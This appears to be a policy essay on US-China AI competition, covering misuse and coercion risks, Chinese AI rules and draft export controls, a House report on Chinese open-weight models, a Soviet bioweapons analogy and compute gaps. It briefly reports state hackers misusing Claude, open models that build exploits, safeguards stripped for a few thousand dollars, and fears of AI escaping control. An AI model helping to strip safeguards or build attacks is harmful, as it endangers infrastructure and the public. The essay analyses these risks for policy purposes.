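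Others at Anthropic have made similar arguments. Jack Clark (2025) told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders personally wanted. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern AI.

### Three dangers in one claim

The claim combines three dangers apart from loss of control: the state might misuse AI itself, its companies might protect their models poorly from criminals and terrorists, and it might use its advantage to coerce other countries.

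A government could use AI to design a biological weapon or shut down another country's power grid. In a democracy, courts, legislators and journalists have a better chance of discovering such a plan and stopping it, but they may not succeed. The United States and Britain both ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how little a developer can see of what the American military does with its model.

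A government also doesn't need to lead in AI to misuse it. In November 2025, Anthropic, a leading American developer, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The US State Department has said for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which both countries deny. Neither country is near the frontier of AI, but either could download an open-weight model or try to steal a better one.

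The danger from criminals and terrorists depends more on how a company releases its models than on where it is based. If a leading Chinese company kept its weights private and vetted its customers, its models would be harder to misuse than those of a leading American company that published everything. How Chinese companies release models while they are behind may also be a poor guide to what they would do if they led. A company that is behind can publish its weights to win users who would otherwise pay for the leader's model, but it has less reason to do this once its own model is the best.

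Coercion is the danger that depends most on which country leads, because a threat works only if the other side cannot match or resist it. It counts as catastrophic misuse only if a government carries out a threat and causes mass deaths or comparable damage. But a government that expected to win easily might be more willing to make such threats.

### From a better model to domination

In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without explaining how the danger would arise.

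Bauschard first asks what a country would be leading in. China might have more robots in its factories while the United States has the better model for mathematics, and the best model in September may be second best in October. He thinks the important question is whether one side can do something to the other that it couldn't do before. If Chinese AI could break into American weapons systems and American AI could neither detect the attack nor repair the damage, China would have a serious advantage, which a higher place in a general ranking would not give it.

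He then asks how a better model becomes military power, since someone still has to mine the minerals, build the drones, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. A country can be ahead in AI and behind in most of these. Any country that tried to dominate the United States or China would also face nuclear weapons, unless its AI could find or disable them. This objection is strongest when the lead is small. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need few factories, and would be much weaker if AI could also design and run the factories.

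Bauschard also asks how China would react to the large American lead that Amodei wants, which Washington might see as a safety margin. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if they believed American companies were close to AGI, in order to act before the advantage became permanent.

His fourth objection is that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes it will obey the Chinese government. This is only partly fair, because Amodei mentions both possibilities and says domination could follow if Chinese projects keep control of their systems. But American companies might also lose control of their AI, so an American lead brings security only if they can control what they build.

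*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, is harsher, accusing the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and refusing to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic's May paper describes two possible worlds in 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one in which China is neck and neck, and it equates the second with authoritarian leadership. This leaves out a step in the argument, because evenly matched countries can also deter each other. The paper recommends keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

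### Chinese rules on misuse

China regulates AI heavily, but most of its binding rules are not aimed at preventing mass deaths. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess the chatbots' safety, and many have had to register them with the government. The technical standard for those assessments lists 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination and people's legal rights. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the internet regulator punished several apps that year for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated material. In July, the authorities were building a safety benchmark that addresses problems such as leaked data and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

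The government's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses catastrophic misuse more directly. The 2025 edition warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Mills reports that version 3.0, from September 2026, extends the framework to AI agents and open-source models. The earlier editions were non-binding guidance. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* adds that a recent statute requires the state to strengthen risk prevention and security supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies. China's legislature has had an AI law on its work plan for two years without publishing an official draft.

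Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was the only Chinese developer among the 16 companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and it missed the February 2025 deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge to test their models for dangers. Outsiders have seen few results. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba failing grades on risk assessment. Moonshot's decision to leave hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training is the clearest public example of a Chinese developer limiting a dangerous ability.

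Some Chinese scientists want firmer limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in calling for "red lines" that no AI should cross. One would prohibit AI from substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's reasons, which a spokesperson gave in an interview with the state news agency. The spokesperson said that AI for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it might endanger China's security and humanity's if "non-state actors" obtained it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of much the same fear.

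The proposal treats different kinds of export very differently.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Exports AI technology for generating and altering malicious code | Banned |
| Exports AI technology for finding software flaws | Restricted |
| Releases AI technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Shares technology already public through open source or papers | Outside the controls |
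| Installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad | Covered |
| Sells access to a restricted model through an app or website | Outside the controls |

The lenient treatment of open releases leaves a large gap if the aim is to keep dangerous tools from terrorists. A company needs permission to install a restricted model for one foreign hospital, but can expect a quick licence to publish weights that anyone in the world can download. The size of the gap depends largely on whether officials classify a general-purpose model that can write exploits as malicious-code technology or as an ordinary open release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, while the ministry was still collecting comments.

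Exempting what is already public makes sense, but it gives companies a reason to publish before the final rules arrive. The government has limited this somewhat by requiring registration in the meantime. The commerce ministry's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), applies the requirement immediately to anyone who licenses a listed technology for use abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing.

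Chinese commentators describe the controls as both a safety measure and a trade measure. In the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the industry researcher Zhao Qiuyan calls them a new way to stop dangerous technology from spreading. Cui Fan, a professor of economics, says they stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's best work, and notes that the United States, the European Union and Japan have export controls of their own. The draft controls also ban exports of the core technology in models trained on sensitive state data, which protects Chinese secrets more than the public.

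The controls could still become useful against misuse. The government would have a list, a licensing office and a record of who exports what. If it later decided that some open weights were too dangerous to publish, it could remove the easy licence without writing a new law.

### The House report on Chinese models

Two committees of the US House of Representatives took a more hostile view of Chinese open weights. On November 20, 2026, their Republican chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use these models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

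The chairmen compare this to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone carriers kept buying it despite official warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An AI model may be harder to remove because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through fraudulent accounts and selling at a loss with state support.

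Most of this concerns trade and dependence, but the narrower evidence about misuse is more alarming. In September an American developer, which the chairmen do not name, reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. If so, defenders had only about five months before attackers could download that skill, compared with about seven months for the simulated networks that Moonshot's model later mastered. The committees add that someone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing.

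The committees also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attack is an example of someone using an open-weight model against the kind of target that worries financial regulators, though it was not a catastrophe, and the hacker in Addis Ababa had earlier used American models to break into companies.

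*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The first measure might protect a power company from a flaw hidden in a model it uses, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading and misusing the same model. The second could even help attackers, because an equally capable American model with published weights would be just as easy to misuse. The chairmen also consider it a danger that Beijing might restrict foreign access to China's best models. That would be a danger to companies that depend on those models, but it might also keep dangerous weights from terrorists.

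### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A country's beliefs about a rival can matter as much as the rival's actions. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a useful test of this because the Soviet Union greatly expanded it just after the United States gave up its own.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. Within about two years, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed weapons. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

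Two beliefs helped to drive the expansion. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon and assumed, wrongly, that the Americans had hidden their programme. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence reinforced this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Soviet scientists also believed, correctly, that they had fallen far behind the West in genetics, and the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov used that lag to persuade the leadership to fund military research.

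The case therefore supports the idea that fear of a rival's lead can drive weapons work. It also shows that a leader's restraint may not reassure anyone, since the country ahead in biology stopped making weapons while the one behind sped up its weapons work.

The Soviet programme also had other causes. The Soviet Union had studied biological weapons since the 1920s. The treaty had no inspections, so cheating carried little risk. Scientists whose field Stalin's government had crippled could get money and laboratories by promising weapons. In late 1991, Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the old American programme was gone. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying the opposite, though they should have welcomed the news if fear had been the only cause.

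### How an American AI lead looks from Beijing

Nathan Paxton's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI. It starts from the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about their rivals and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and executives say that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity, and also that the United States must stay ahead and keep China out. Chinese leaders might reasonably find that combination threatening. They might then grow more suspicious of American intentions in biology, even if the United States has no biological weapons programme.

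Paxton offers no evidence that this has happened. He also notes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so a state may not want them even if it is afraid. But intentions in biology are unusually hard to judge, because the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic faced this problem when it investigated users whose research might have supported a weapon. It considered their requests, their country and their institution's credibility. In one case its filters let the answers through because the user was studying how to weaken a pathogen, which is also a way to make some vaccines.

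The Soviet case suggests that words alone would not reassure China. Inspections might help more, and so might showing Chinese experts how American companies restrict biological work, as long as this did not teach them how to get around the restrictions. China is harder to reassure when an American company advertises its lead as a way to defeat China.

### A common enemy

Both governments have strong reasons to keep AI-designed weapons from terrorists. An engineered disease released in either country would soon reach the other, and the two economies share suppliers, software and banks. Neither government could deter a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible. Stopping such a group doesn't require either country to give up its military ambitions.

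In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. It donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American led the campaign's final phase. During the same years, the Soviet military was turning smallpox into a weapon. Rivals can cooperate against a shared danger without trusting each other, but their cooperation is poor evidence of what else they are doing.

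After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits, according to both governments' statements, reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House using the term "Super Intelligence", which Trump prefers, and the Chinese government using "AI". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

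A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. Suppose malware disables several American banks, and investigators trace it to servers in China. Chinese officials could use the hotline to deny involvement, share what they know and help find the attackers before the United States retaliates. But a hotline works only if both governments answer it, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

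The channel also deals with incidents after they begin. To stop terrorists from getting help in the first place, both countries could require DNA suppliers to screen orders, warn each other about groups seeking weapons, and agree on abilities that no company should release in open-weight models. Sharing details of software flaws would be harder, because each government could use them against the other. China's commerce ministry told Xie and Huang that it wanted talks on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. Amodei also wants such coordination, but warns that it would be hard to check whether authoritarian governments comply.

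### The computing gap

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so China is unlikely to take the lead soon simply by spending more on training. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. An analysis cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

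By the rough formula for a follower's lag, a developer with one-fourteenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. For the budget gap alone to produce that lag, the cost of reaching a given ability would have to fall about ninety-fold a year, which is hard to believe. Comparing two data centres is also a crude way to compare budgets, since companies use their chips to serve customers too. Chinese developers have other help, which Anthropic says includes smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation. According to Just Security, a White House official has accused Moonshot of using all three, including distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

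Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Stricter chip controls might lengthen the American lead, but China could still overtake the United States through theft, a better training method or a long American pause. If American companies may slow down only by the length of their lead, seven months is well short of the extra year or two Amodei wants for safety work. To get that time, the United States would have to hold China back much further or reach an agreement with it, and holding China back may make an agreement harder to reach.

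Holding China back would also hinder terrorists less than it would hinder the Chinese state. If every Chinese model had disappeared in early December, attackers who wanted a downloadable model could have used Amazon's Ergo instead, which would have set them back by only about three months.
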